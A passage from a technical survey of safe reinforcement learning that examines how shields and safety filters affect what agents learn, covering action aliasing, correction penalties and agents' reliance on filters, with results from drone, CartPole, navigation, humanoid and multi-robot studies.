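This is why the *Snake* result and the theorem are compatible. The strict shields removed risky corridors whenever a safer one was available, so the network saw the outcome of entering a risky corridor only when every option was risky. In the supervisor experiment, the override sometimes failed, because the agents took a random action 10 percent of the time, even in the supervisor's simulation, and could pass the check by accident. By calculation, a trained Q-learner would get to exploit the flaw in about 6 percent of its real tasks, or well over 200,000 times in ten million steps. The experiment therefore confirms the theory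 in a case where the agent had ample experience of the forbidden action.

Orseau and Armstrong had seen the problem and required θ to stay below 1, approaching it only in the limit. In one of their schedules, the agent explores with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, and interruptions fail with probability 1/√n. With two actions, the chance that the environment receives the less favoured one is then 1/(2n). Over a million visits, the environment would receive that action about seven times on average. This expected total keeps growing without limit as visits continue, and the proof requires only that. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to several agents and listed two separate requirements. The update must not depend on the interruptions, and the agent must keep trying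 every action in every state. Q-learning's update meets the first requirement by design, but whether the agent can meet the second depends on the supervisor.

Seven exceptions in a million may be acceptable for an off-switch, but for a shield that prevents fatal crashes, they are seven crashes for each dangerous state. In practice, an agent may need less experience than the theorem requires. If a jump always has the same result and the step size is 1 for the first visit (as in Langlois and Everitt's algorithm), one fall sets the agent's estimate for that jump to −100. The proof does not require real accidents, so an accurate simulator could supply the missing updates, but the learner must still receive some information about the outcome.

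Missing coverage can also distort the estimates for safe actions. Suppose the jump's estimate starts at 20 and never changes. Q-learning's maximum then passes the 20 back to the state before the cliff, making the approach look far better than its true value of 8. Krasowski and colleagues describe the usual fix, which is to take the maximum over permitted actions only. This keeps the false value from spreading, but it also makes the update depend on the shield. The agent now learns the best policy among permitted actions, and the result about ignoring corrections no longer applies.

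Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that if an agent's estimates are correct for all safe actions, picking the safe action with the highest estimate gives the best safe policy. The choice must still be restricted to safe actions after training, because the highest estimate overall may belong to an unsafe action the agent has never tried. Projecting an unrestricted choice onto the nearest safe action can give a worse result. For example, suppose steering angles up to 0.5 are safe and the best is 0.2, but the agent's estimates peak at 0.8, which it has never tried. Projection would execute 0.5, which is safe but worse than 0.2.

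The same gap can affect a learned shield. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a safety filter with a critic that evaluates a robot's proposed actions. Standard training of the critic uses data from a cautious policy, which may never grasp a bag. The data then rarely includes the result of dragging a bag along a table, although the critic will have to evaluate that sort of action in use.

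### Recording the proposed action

All of these results assume that the agent updates the executed action. If it updates its proposal instead, Q-learning solves a different equation. Let C(s, p) be the action that the environment receives when the agent proposes p in state s:

Q(s, p) = R(s, C(s, p)) + γ E[ max Q(s′, p′) ]

If Q-learning records the agent's proposed action before it is modified, the correction becomes part of the environment, and the agent learns which proposals work best given the corrections. Langlois and Everitt point out that their Q-learner would have avoided the whisky if it had recorded its actions this way. This works only when the correction depends only on the current state and the action the agent chooses there, so it could not represent the supervisor who looked at the agent's behaviour in a simulation.

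An agent that records proposed actions can safely propose the jump as often as the theorem requires, so coverage is no longer a problem. But its experience comes from a world in which the shield makes jumps harmless. An agent that records executed actions would learn about the world without the shield, but it can't learn what the jump does there because the shield blocks it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic learn from the executed action and not only from the unsafe proposal, but practice has often differed. Of the 17 general-purpose methods Krasowski and colleagues list that replace or project unsafe actions, eleven credit the proposal (six with a correction penalty and five without), and only two credit the executed action.

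Krasowski and colleagues also compared the options on a simulated drone that had to hold its position, using five algorithms with ten random seeds each. Crediting the proposed action and adding a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Crediting the executed action helped when the shield projected unsafe actions to the nearest safe one, but lowered performance when the shield replaced them with random safe ones. They measured these results with the shield on. Fewer interventions suggest that the agents proposed fewer unsafe actions in the states they visited, but an agent without a shield may reach other states.

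Krasowski and colleagues attribute the mixed results to some algorithms' need for data from their own current policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, compares how likely the new and old policies are to choose each recorded action. This comparison becomes unreliable if a shield substituted an action that the agent would hardly ever choose. The researchers therefore recommend crediting the executed action only when using an off-policy method such as Q-learning.

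*FAITH* (2026), a method for robots and other complex systems, takes the same approach. It trains its task policy with PPO, using the likelihood of the proposed action and the return from the filtered run, so the policy adapts to the filter's interventions. A separate safety critic learns from stored experience that includes unsafe and near-boundary transitions. The complete system therefore has information about danger, but the task policy is trained to act with the filter present, which fits the plan to use the policy and filter together.

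There is much less theory on policy gradient methods without a filter. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method, in a one-step task with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where a supervisor favoured whichever actions the agent was least likely to choose. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the actions with rewards of 1 and 0. This policy earned −0.54 under supervision, compared with 0.55 for the evolution strategy. It would earn 0.51 without supervision, compared with 1 for Q-learning's policy. REINFORCE therefore didn't find the best policy for either setting, and Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

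Two agents can therefore train behind the same shield and differ in how much they rely on it. If the shield occasionally lets a jump through, a Q-learner that records executed actions can learn that jumping is worth −100. One that records proposed actions will average those rare falls with the harmless outcomes of the jumps the shield corrected. The results of a test that removes the shield are hard to interpret without knowing the learning rule and which action the agent recorded.

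## When many unsafe actions receive the same correction

At the cliff, the shield had only one unsafe action to correct. A robot that sets its own steering or thrust has infinitely many, and its filter usually projects each of them onto the nearest safe action. With C(s, p) again standing for the action executed after proposal p in state s, the filter computes

C(s, p) = argmin ‖a − p‖², over all actions a that are safe in s

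The double bars stand for ordinary distance.

Suppose a small robot chooses a forward and a sideways acceleration, and a wall ahead makes any forward acceleration above 0.5 unsafe. The filter changes the proposals (0.6, 0.2), (0.9, 0.2) and (3, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.2), because that is the closest safe action to all three. It changes (0.9, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.3), so the robot still controls its sideways motion. But if a second wall also makes sideways accelerations above 0.5 unsafe, every proposal with both accelerations above 0.5 becomes (0.5, 0.5).

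Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, work out what this action aliasing does to learning.

### Why the learner has no direction to improve in

When the agent records its proposals, the value of a proposal p depends on p only through C(s, p). Aliased proposals therefore earn the same reward and lead to the same next state, so an accurate critic gives them all the same value.

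This is a problem because an agent can't compare infinitely many actions one at a time. Many algorithms for continuous actions train a second network, the actor, to choose the action, and adjust it by following the critic's slope. If the critic gives a slightly lower acceleration a higher value, the actor shifts its choice downwards.

Suppose the reward for executing a forward acceleration a is −(a − 0.3)², so that 0.3 is best. When the filter is on, it replaces every proposal above 0.5 with 0.5, so all of these proposals earn −(0.5 − 0.3)² = −0.04. An actor that proposes 0.9 therefore gets a gradient of zero and can't learn that 0.6 would be less wrong and 3 more wrong. It keeps proposing 0.9, and its reward is −0.04 per step until the filter is turned off and the robot accelerates into the wall.

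Markgraf and colleagues show the same thing with a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) in a single fixed state. After 50 updates against a critic trained on filtered outcomes, the actor's proposals were still outside the safe set, and even the corrected action was not the best safe one. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute a much larger failure to aliasing: robot teams trained with a filter collided in 98.3 percent of episodes when they ran without it.

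### Placing the filter in the environment or in the policy

So far the filter has been part of the environment, and the critic has had to infer its effect from the results. The alternative is to make the filter the last layer of the policy. The critic then evaluates only executed actions, and training passes the critic's slope back through the filter to the actor using the chain rule:

change in value per change in proposal = (change in value per change in executed action) × (change in executed action per change in proposal)

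The critic can now learn that an executed acceleration of 0.5 is too high, and in the example its slope there is −0.4. But the second factor is zero, because moving the proposal from 0.9 to 0.89 leaves the executed action at 0.5. The product is therefore zero, and the actor again learns nothing about its forward acceleration. It can still improve its sideways acceleration, unless it is in the corner between the two walls, where the gradient is zero in both directions.

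Markgraf and colleagues proved that the two arrangements have the same optimal values, so any difference between them comes from the learning process. For some algorithms there is no difference. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), for example, makes the same updates wherever the filter sits, because it samples actions from a learned distribution and its critic estimates only the value of states.

The filter's position matters for algorithms such as TD3, whose actor outputs a single action and follows the slope of an action-value critic. Where unsafe actions receive the same correction, the gradient is exactly zero and stays that way if the filter is part of the policy, but if the filter is part of the environment, the gradient is zero only if the critic is accurate. A neural network rarely fits a perfectly flat region, and its errors may leave a slope that happens to be useful.

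### Penalties that grow with the correction

When the filter is in the environment, the usual remedy is a correction penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w‖p − C(s, p)‖²

The weight w sets the penalty's strength. With w = 1, proposing 0.9 is worth −0.04 − 0.4² = −0.20 and proposing 0.6 is worth −0.05. The slope at 0.9 is now −0.8, which moves the actor towards the boundary. The penalty's slope falls to zero at the boundary, but the task's slope is −0.4 just inside it. A neural network tends to blur the two slopes, so the actor should continue into the safe set.

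A constant penalty of 1 for every correction gives the unsafe actions 0.6, 0.9 and 3 the same value, −1.04. This lowers the critic's values for these actions but leaves them as flat as before. The value does jump at the boundary, so an agent that sometimes proposes a safe action by chance can learn from the difference. An agent close to the boundary can also learn if the network smooths the jump into a slope. An agent far outside the boundary has no gradient to follow. Constant penalties worked at the cliff because there were only two actions to rank.

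However, a squared penalty is very small for small violations. If the best action for the task lies beyond the wall, the agent tends towards the boundary, and the penalty for proposing 0.55 is only 0.0025. This overshoot is harmless while the filter is on, but the robot breaks the limit when the filter is off.

When the filter is inside the policy, a reward penalty does not remove the zero in the chain rule, because the actor's gradient still passes through the filter. Researchers instead add the squared correction directly to the actor's training objective. This loss pushes an unsafe proposal only as far as the safety boundary, and it does not account for later corrections the action may cause. Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a separate network that predicts total future penalties from the agent's proposals. Its gradient reaches the actor without passing through the filter.

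### What helped on four tasks

They compared these methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point robot around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They gave each method seven training runs and tried each remedy at weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives TD3's average return with the filter on, using the best weight for each remedy. Values closer to zero are better.

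| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With direct loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Point robot | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse on three of the tasks than putting it in the environment, partly because several training runs failed to converge. Both remedies for this helped on every task. In statistical tests, at least one of them always matched or beat the reward penalty, though training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long as with the filter in the environment. Choosing the best of four weights makes all the remedies look better than they are. The returns also varied widely, with a standard deviation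 of about 20 for the point robot.

The reward penalty helped the quadrotor, made little difference to the point robot, and lowered returns on the other two tasks. On the pendulum, the TD3 agent without a penalty hardly ever needed correcting, so there was almost nothing to repair, and a penalty weight of 2 lowered its return to −45.5. With A2C on the same task and no penalty, the filter intervened about 170 times per episode and the return was −177. A weight of 0.5 cut this to less than one intervention per episode and raised the return to −24.6, but at a weight of 2 the return was −156. The direct loss gave returns of roughly −7 to −8 at every weight.

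The filter stayed on in all these tests, so they don't show which remedy best prepares an agent to act without it. The number of interventions gives some indication, but it often ranks the remedies differently from the return. On the quadrotor, the best direct loss raised the return by 17 points but only reduced interventions from 200 to about 193 per episode. In the building, a reward penalty with a weight of 1 eliminated interventions but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1. The penalty critic had the highest return there, with about 12 interventions per episode. These counts don't distinguish small corrections from large ones, but the results suggest that the agent that performs best with a filter may be a poor choice to run without it.

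Newer methods also address the gap between proposed and corrected actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds an "anticipation loss" that pulls proposed actions towards their corrected versions, and trains the policy through the filter. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) replaces the abrupt switch to a safe fallback with a gradual one, so the actor still has a usable gradient as it nears danger.

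How well an agent learns behind a filter depends on more than aliasing. Aliasing is most complete when the filter hands control to a backup controller, because the executed action then does not depend on the agent's proposal at all. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents and compared backup controllers against projection filters. They still concluded that a backup controller with a predefined safe region was the most conducive to learning. They tested their agents with and without the filter, and warned that training with one always carries a risk of dependence.

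### Runs that never began to learn

Markgraf and colleagues saw TD3 fail to converge only when the filter was in the policy. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, found that aliasing can also stop learning completely when the filter is in the environment. Their clearest case was CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They trained five agents to balance in place and five to follow a moving target, all with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm whose actor also follows the slope of a critic.

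Four of the ten runs never learned. Their returns stayed between 8 and 32, while the others reached about 136. In one of the failed runs, the filter mapped 55 percent of the action range onto a single action, and the critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a run that learned. The action in CartPole is a single number, the force on the cart, so when the filter corrects it, the agent has no other part of the action to improve. Kushwaha and Biron think runs stall when the filter maps much of the range onto one action early in training and the critic learns that the choice of action makes no difference.

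They then added the squared correction penalty, measuring corrections relative to half the width of the action range. With a weight of 0.3, all four stalled runs recovered to returns of 134 to 137, and the healthy runs were unaffected. With a weight of 1, one run recovered only partly. Ten runs are too few to estimate how often stalls occur, but aliasing is a convincing explanation for these stalls because the critic was flat and the same four runs recovered with the penalty.

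Training the critic on executed actions did not reliably fix the problem. Even with the penalty, one of ten such runs stalled, with a return of 31 and a violation in 92 percent of its episodes. The actor still chose among proposed actions, and wherever the filter intervened, the actor relied on the critic's estimates for actions the critic had never trained on. One failure in ten is weak evidence that this method is worse than recording the proposed actions, which led to no failures once the penalty was in place.

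Kushwaha and Biron also tested the agents with the filter switched off after training. The CartPole agents trained with both a filter and a penalty had no violations in the main tests, where the filter stayed on. Without it, they broke a limit it had protected in 29.5 percent of balancing episodes and 15.3 percent of tracking episodes. Whether this counts as skill degradation depends on the comparison. Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty broke the limits in 32.4 and 58.0 percent of episodes, but nothing in their training specifically discouraged violations. Agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for each violation learned from the violations they committed, and broke the limits in only 6.0 and 1.2 percent of episodes. On the four quadrotor tasks, the filtered agents were nearly as safe without the filter, with violations in at most 2.1 percent of episodes on average.

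### A quadrotor that needed its filter

Reliance depended strongly on the penalty weight in the quadrotor study by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. They trained a simulated drone with PPO to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. At each of 250 steps it earned up to 1 point for being close to its target position. The position limits were 5 percent tighter than the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break them.

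The filtered agents had a squared correction penalty and began every episode in a state from which the filter could keep them safe. The other agents had neither, though some received a constant penalty for breaking a limit. Each method had five training runs, tested from 100 starting points. The scores below leave out all penalties, so they measure only how well the drone followed the path.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
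|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

At a weight of 1, the agents had the best score of all with the filter but could hardly fly the path without it. They scored 31 without the filter, while a drone that stayed a metre from its target throughout would score about 34. Agents trained without a filter scored 222, so this is severe degradation as well as reliance. The safe starting states may have contributed, but they were the same at every weight, so the improvement from 31 to 211 came from the stronger penalty.

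An engineer who tuned the weight with the filter on would choose 1 over 10 to gain 3.4 points, and would not see the 183-point loss when the filter is removed. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues intended the filter to stay on, so 1 was the better choice for their purpose. On a real drone with the filter on, agents trained this way scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for agents trained with no filter and no penalty.

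The average score of 210.7 at a weight of 10 also includes some poor flights. The standard deviation was 50 without the filter and 14 with it. The score does not measure safety. Without the filter, agents from every training method broke the limits, although those with heavier penalties did so less often.

Kushwaha and Biron's quadrotors seldom broke the protected limits on their own, perhaps partly because of how the tasks were designed. Kushwaha and Biron adjusted their flight path so that a drone could follow it within the limits, whereas the reward in the figure-eight task kept drawing the drone towards positions that the filter would not allow.

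## A navigating robot trained with a filter, a penalty, or both

In the quadrotor removal tests, every agent trained with a filter had also received correction penalties, so the results could not show what the filter does alone. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated robot with a filter, with a penalty, with both and with neither, then tested every version without a filter. The comparison separates the effect of correcting an agent's actions from the effect of telling the agent that they needed correcting.

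### A speed limit that tightens near obstacles

The filter uses a control barrier function, a formula h that measures how far the robot is from danger. It is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. In the navigation task, h is the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle or wall. The filter enforces one inequality:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant. Driving towards an obstacle makes h shrink, so the inequality limits the robot's approach speed, and the limit falls as the gap closes. With α = 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from an obstacle may approach it at up to 2 metres per second. At 0.5 metres the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at contact it is zero. A robot that always drives at the limit closes the same fraction of the gap every second and never touches the obstacle.

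Like the projection filter at the wall, this filter reduces any approach speed above the limit to the limit and leaves sideways motion unchanged, so it also produces action aliasing.

Because only the nearest obstacle counts, a short formula gives the corrected velocity and the filter does not have to solve an optimisation problem at every step. This saves a lot of computation when thousands of simulated robots train at once. But the inequality describes continuous motion, whereas a simulator moves the robot in jumps of length Δt. Yang and colleagues proved that after k jumps

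h_k ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h₀ − μ/(αΔt)

where μ is the largest error that comes from treating h as if it changed at a constant rate during a jump. This error shrinks faster than Δt does, so the last term vanishes as the jumps get shorter. They consider jumps of 0.01 seconds or less short enough in practice. For a single round obstacle the error is harmless anyway. Gadipudi and colleagues showed that a straight jump always leaves the robot at least as far from such an obstacle as the constant-rate estimate predicts.

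The proof assumes that h is smooth, but in the navigation task h is not quite smooth. Where two obstacles are equally near, which one counts as nearest changes abruptly, and a correction for one does not account for the other.

### Four training conditions

Each robot had to reach a goal in a flat, walled world. The start, goal and obstacles were placed at random, but the robot always started in a safe position. All four versions trained for 1,500 steps in 4,096 parallel copies of the task. Yang and colleagues then tested them in 1,000 random environments. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal and failed if it hit something.

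The version with no protection learned from the ordinary task rewards. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for a collision and 10 for running out of time. It also earned up to 20 points per step for progress towards the goal and 0.01 for each step it survived.

The filter-only version had the same rewards, but the filter corrected its actions. The penalty-only version executed its own actions, safe or not, and lost points whenever it broke the barrier's speed limit. The fourth version had both the filter and the penalty.

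The table shows the percentage of successful runs. In the disturbed tests, a random push changed the robot's velocity at every step, typically by about a fifth of its top speed.

| Training | With filter | Without filter | With filter, disturbed | Without filter, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | not tested | 51.4 | not tested | 55.0 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 | 96.7 | 36.8 |
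| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9 | not tested | 87.6 |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0 | 92.7 | 99.0 | 91.7 |

### The filter's effect with and without a penalty

Without its filter, the filter-only robot succeeded in 127 fewer of the 1,000 test environments than the robot trained without protection. This is skill degradation as well as reliance, and the gap is much too large to come from luck in the choice of environments. A likely reason is that the collision penalty almost never applied during filtered training. With the filter on, driving straight for the goal works well, because the filter slows the robot in front of an obstacle and lets it slide around. Gadipudi and colleagues note that the collision penalties in their reward never took effect under their filter.

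The unprotected robot is a low standard for comparison, though, because it failed nearly half the time. The rewards help to explain its failures. A single step at full speed towards the goal earned a reward 20 times the size of the collision penalty, so a crash presumably reduced the robot's total reward mainly by preventing further progress. A heavier collision penalty might have produced a more careful unprotected robot and a wider gap. Kushwaha and Biron's results with CartPole agents, which learned from penalties for the violations they committed, suggest this too.

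The penalty made a far larger difference than the filter. When the robot was tested without the filter, adding the penalty to filtered training raised success from 38.7 to 92.7 percent, and adding it to unfiltered training raised success from 51.4 to 91.9 percent. Adding the filter to training that already had the penalty gained only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. So training with the filter did harm when the robot got no signal that it had been corrected, but little or no harm when the penalty provided that signal.

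The filter mainly made training safer and faster. According to Yang and colleagues, both versions with a filter learned faster than the others and avoided safety violations during training, while the penalty-only robot had to break the limits to learn from the penalty. Those violations are harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot they could rule out the penalty-only method, even though its final policy was almost as good.

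Training with the filter may also have helped the robot cope with disturbances. In the disturbed tests without a filter, the robot trained with both the filter and the penalty did 4.1 points better than the robot trained with only the penalty, a larger difference than chance variation in the test environments would usually produce.

In the disturbed tests, the penalty also helped a robot that keeps its filter. Without disturbance, the two filtered versions were indistinguishable while their filters were on, at 98.8 and 99.0 percent. With disturbance, the filter-only robot failed 33 times in 1,000 and the robot with both filter and penalty failed 10 times. The filter calculates its corrections as if the robot will move at exactly the velocity it executes, so a push can carry the robot past the limit. A robot that relies on the filter and habitually drives at the limit has little room for such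 errors.

Even the best-trained robot relied on its filter to some extent. Without the filter, its success rate fell by only 6.3 points, but its failures rose from 10 to 73 in 1,000 environments.

These comparisons share a weakness with the *Snake* results. Yang and colleagues give one figure per condition and no spread across training runs, so small differences such as the 4.1 points could reflect one lucky run. The disturbed tests also may not be fully separate evidence. Yang and colleagues write that they trained four variants and tested twelve, which suggests that they added the disturbance only during testing, but elsewhere they describe training with it. If the same four trained robots were used in both tests, a lucky or unlucky training run would affect both columns. The 54-point effect of the penalty is large enough to be credible despite these doubts, at least for a single robot.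 Gadipudi and colleagues found that the method did worse with several robots.

### How the penalty works

The penalty combines two measures of how unsafe a proposed velocity v is:

penalty term = 100 × [ min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖² / 0.25) − 1 ]

The expression ∇h·v is the rate at which h would change if the robot executed v, and v_safe is the velocity the filter would substitute. The penalty-only robot also needs this calculation, although no filter corrects its velocity.

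The part with "min" measures excess speed. It is zero if the proposal respects the barrier's limit, and otherwise it equals the amount by which the robot is approaching too fast. The exponential part measures the correction. It is zero when the filter would change nothing and falls towards −1 as the correction grows.

Suppose a robot is half a metre from an obstacle, with a speed limit of 0.5 metres per second. If it proposes to approach at 0.6, it loses 10 points for excess speed and about 4 for the correction. If it proposes 2, it loses 150 points for excess speed and almost exactly 100 for the correction. The correction penalty is nearly flat that far above the limit, so proposing 1.9 instead of 2 would barely change it, but would reduce the excess-speed penalty by 10 points. The excess-speed penalty also keeps the same slope all the way to the limit, where a squared correction penalty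 fades to almost nothing.

This penalty is strong: a step at full speed towards the goal can earn 20 points, but an excess of only 0.2 metres per second loses the robot about 35. Proposals that the filter would treat alike therefore earn different rewards. Yang and colleagues did not test the two parts separately or report results for other weights, so we can't tell from the experiment which part matters more, or whether a weaker penalty would have left the robot as dependent as the quadrotors that trained with a low correction weight.

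At least one version of the paper prints "max" instead of "min" in the excess-speed part. As printed, the formula would reward the robot for staying well inside the limit and would not penalize excess speed. But the paper's explanation describes a penalty for actions that trigger the filter, which requires "min", and later work from the same laboratory uses "min".

The flat, early penalties of the informed shield in *Snake* closed less than half of the gap to unshielded training. The navigation penalty is applied to each proposed velocity and grows with the danger, so the robot learns how much too fast it is going. That may explain part of the difference in results, although the *Snake* learner also had to match a much stronger unshielded agent.

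### Humanoid robots without a filter

Yang and colleagues then used both the filter and the penalty to train a policy in simulation for the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid robot. They transferred the policy to the physical robot without further training and ran it without the filter.

A barrier that covered every joint of a humanoid would be hard to design, so the barriers used simplified descriptions of its motion. For obstacle avoidance, the robot was treated as a disc moving across the floor, as in the navigation task. For stairs, h was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the face of the next step. The barrier limited how fast the foot could approach that face, which discouraged the robot from stubbing its toe.

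In the obstacle test, a camera located the obstacles and the robot received velocity commands that would have made it walk into them. Recordings of the barrier value and of the commanded and actual velocities show that the robot deviated from these commands to avoid a collision. These measurements come from a run on one course, and without a count of attempts and failures, we can't estimate how often the robot would succeed.

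The stair tests are demonstrations. The robot climbed wooden steps 14 centimetres high indoors and two concrete staircases outdoors. It could not see the stairs and had to judge them from sensors in its body, so it could not calculate the stair barrier as it climbed, and a filter based on that barrier could not have run. On steps 30 centimetres high, the robot trained with the combined method went up and down, while one trained without it clipped a step and stumbled.

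That contrast does not isolate the effect of the barrier, because the stair training also changed the reward for lifting the feet and penalized the force on the swinging foot. Either change might help a robot climb high steps. The researchers also did not test a humanoid trained with only the filter or only the penalty, so the evidence that the penalty preserves skill after the filter is removed comes from the navigation task.

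A later study, *PAC-MAN* (Yang, Li and Ames, 2026), did count attempts. It trained the same type of robot to dodge balls, with a penalty based on the gap between the ball and each part of the robot's body. Training did not include a filter, so the result doesn't show how a penalty and a filter work together. The physical robot dodged 19 of 20 balls thrown by hand. With so few throws, its true success rate could be from about 75 percent to nearly 100 percent, and no robot trained without the penalty was given the same test.

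Their simulations show that such a penalty can also lower the robot's success rate. With a fixed camera on the robot's head, the penalty raised success against single throws from 86 to 90 percent. When the robot was given the ball's exact position, the penalty lowered success from 98 to 88 percent. A more elaborate penalty, based on the corrections of a whole-body filter, lowered success with the fixed camera from 86 to 76 percent in tests where the robot walked back to its place between throws. With a camera that followed the ball, the success rate after the same training was 90 percent, compared with 92 percent without any barrier penalty.

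The researchers suspect that a robot cannot learn to respect a barrier it cannot perceive accurately. This fits the results for the more elaborate penalty, which performed worst when the robot's view was poorest. But it does not explain why the simpler penalty lowered performance by 10 points when the robot had perfect information about the ball.

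## Robot teams trained with a filter and flown without it

A single simulated robot trained with a correction penalty reached its goal in about nine of ten environments after its filter was removed. Gadipudi and colleagues sought the same result for teams of robots without changing the reward. They addressed the two lost signals separately. They trained the policy only on executed actions, so that unsafe proposals earned no credit. To make up for the missing near-collision states, they generated artificial ones, had the filter compute the right action in each, and trained the policy to copy it.

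### Why a team might drop its filter

In a team, whether one robot's move is safe depends on what the others do, so the filter has to correct all the proposals together. It looks for the joint action closest to the proposed one, subject to limits on how fast each robot can approach any obstacle, wall or other robot. Going from three robots to twenty raises the number of pairs from 3 to 190, and it raised the calculation time from 0.3 milliseconds to 16.9. The longer time is about a third of the 50 milliseconds between control steps, not counting the time needed to collect the robots' positions and proposals. The learned policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot at every team size.

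Engineers could also split the filter among the robots instead of removing it. *The Robotarium* (2016), which describes a robot swarm laboratory open to outside researchers, reports that a central filter takes 78 milliseconds per step with 100 robots, while a split one takes 5.4 milliseconds per robot. Gadipudi and colleagues compare computing times only with the joint filter, which makes the case for removing the filter look stronger than it is.

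When the filter is split between robots, two robots that share a limit must divide the responsibility for respecting it, and a poor division can leave a robot with no action that satisfies all its limits. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, chose the division that left the worst-placed robot as much room as possible. In their simulations, this cut the share of control steps without a solution from about 50 percent to 6.2 percent, and the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 to 24, out of 160. A central filter can also have no solution. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, describe states in which any two robots can still avoid each other but the whole group cannot.

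### Learning values from executed actions only

For the first problem, Gadipudi and colleagues used implicit Q-learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced this method for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. Ordinary Q-learning often fails on such data because it uses the highest estimated action value, which can be a false estimate for an untried action, as it was for the jump at the cliff.

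Implicit Q-learning never evaluates an unrecorded action. It keeps two estimates, Q(s, a) for recorded actions and V(s) for the state as a whole, and fits V to the recorded values of Q by minimising

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The term 1(u < 0) is 1 when V is too high for that action and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.7, the setting for the robot teams, an underestimate adds 0.7u² to the loss and an overestimate adds 0.3u², which pushes V above the average. Suppose the record for some state contains two equally common actions, worth 1 and 0. Their average is 0.5, but V settles at 0.7. With τ = 0.9 it would settle at 0.9, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action.

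The method then updates Q towards r + γV(s′), so the usual maximum over next actions disappears. Finally, it trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with weights proportional to

exp( β [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ] )

With β = 3, the action worth 1 counts about 20 times as much as the action worth 0.

In the robot teams, the recorded actions are those the filter let through or substituted. If a robot near a wall proposes an acceleration of 0.9 and the filter executes 0.5, the policy learns to imitate 0.5. The proposal of 0.9 is never assigned a value that action aliasing could inflate. Gadipudi and colleagues also gave corrected actions up to six times the normal weight.

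This goes further than Kushwaha and Biron's CartPole runs, which trained only the critic on executed actions, because here the policy copies those actions too. It also takes less computation. Most other methods for recorded data sample a new next action from the policy, and each sample would have to pass through the joint filter. Gadipudi and colleagues estimate that this would require 8,192 filter calculations, or about 3 seconds, for every simulation step.

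At the cliff, an agent trained this way would learn to copy the recorded walks down the path but would learn nothing about the jump. That is fine as long as it copies accurately and stays in states like those recorded.

### Using the filter in states the team never reached

The training data contains no examples of states close to danger, but a filter can calculate a safe action for any state, including one that no robot has entered. Gadipudi and colleagues use this in their second remedy, off-support safety-filter distillation, which trains the robots' policy to reproduce the filter's outputs in states missing from the data.

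At each update, they assembled 256 joint states. About 40 percent were synthetic, with robots placed within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or one another and heading towards it. Another 30 percent came from the training record, and the rest were recorded states with random shifts in position and speed. For each state, a simple hand-written controller proposed an action that moved the robots towards their goals and around whatever was in the way. The filter corrected the proposal, and the policy learned to match the result:

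distillation loss = average of ‖policy's action − filter's action‖²

No robot carries out these actions, so no robot can crash. Methods that query an expert on the learner's own states must first let the learner reach those states. An extra term penalised the policy at the same states for exceeding the approach-speed limits.

With the default settings, distillation made up most of the policy's training objective. The policy therefore largely imitates the hand-written controller with a filter attached, with some adjustment from reinforcement learning.

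### Three robots, then sixteen

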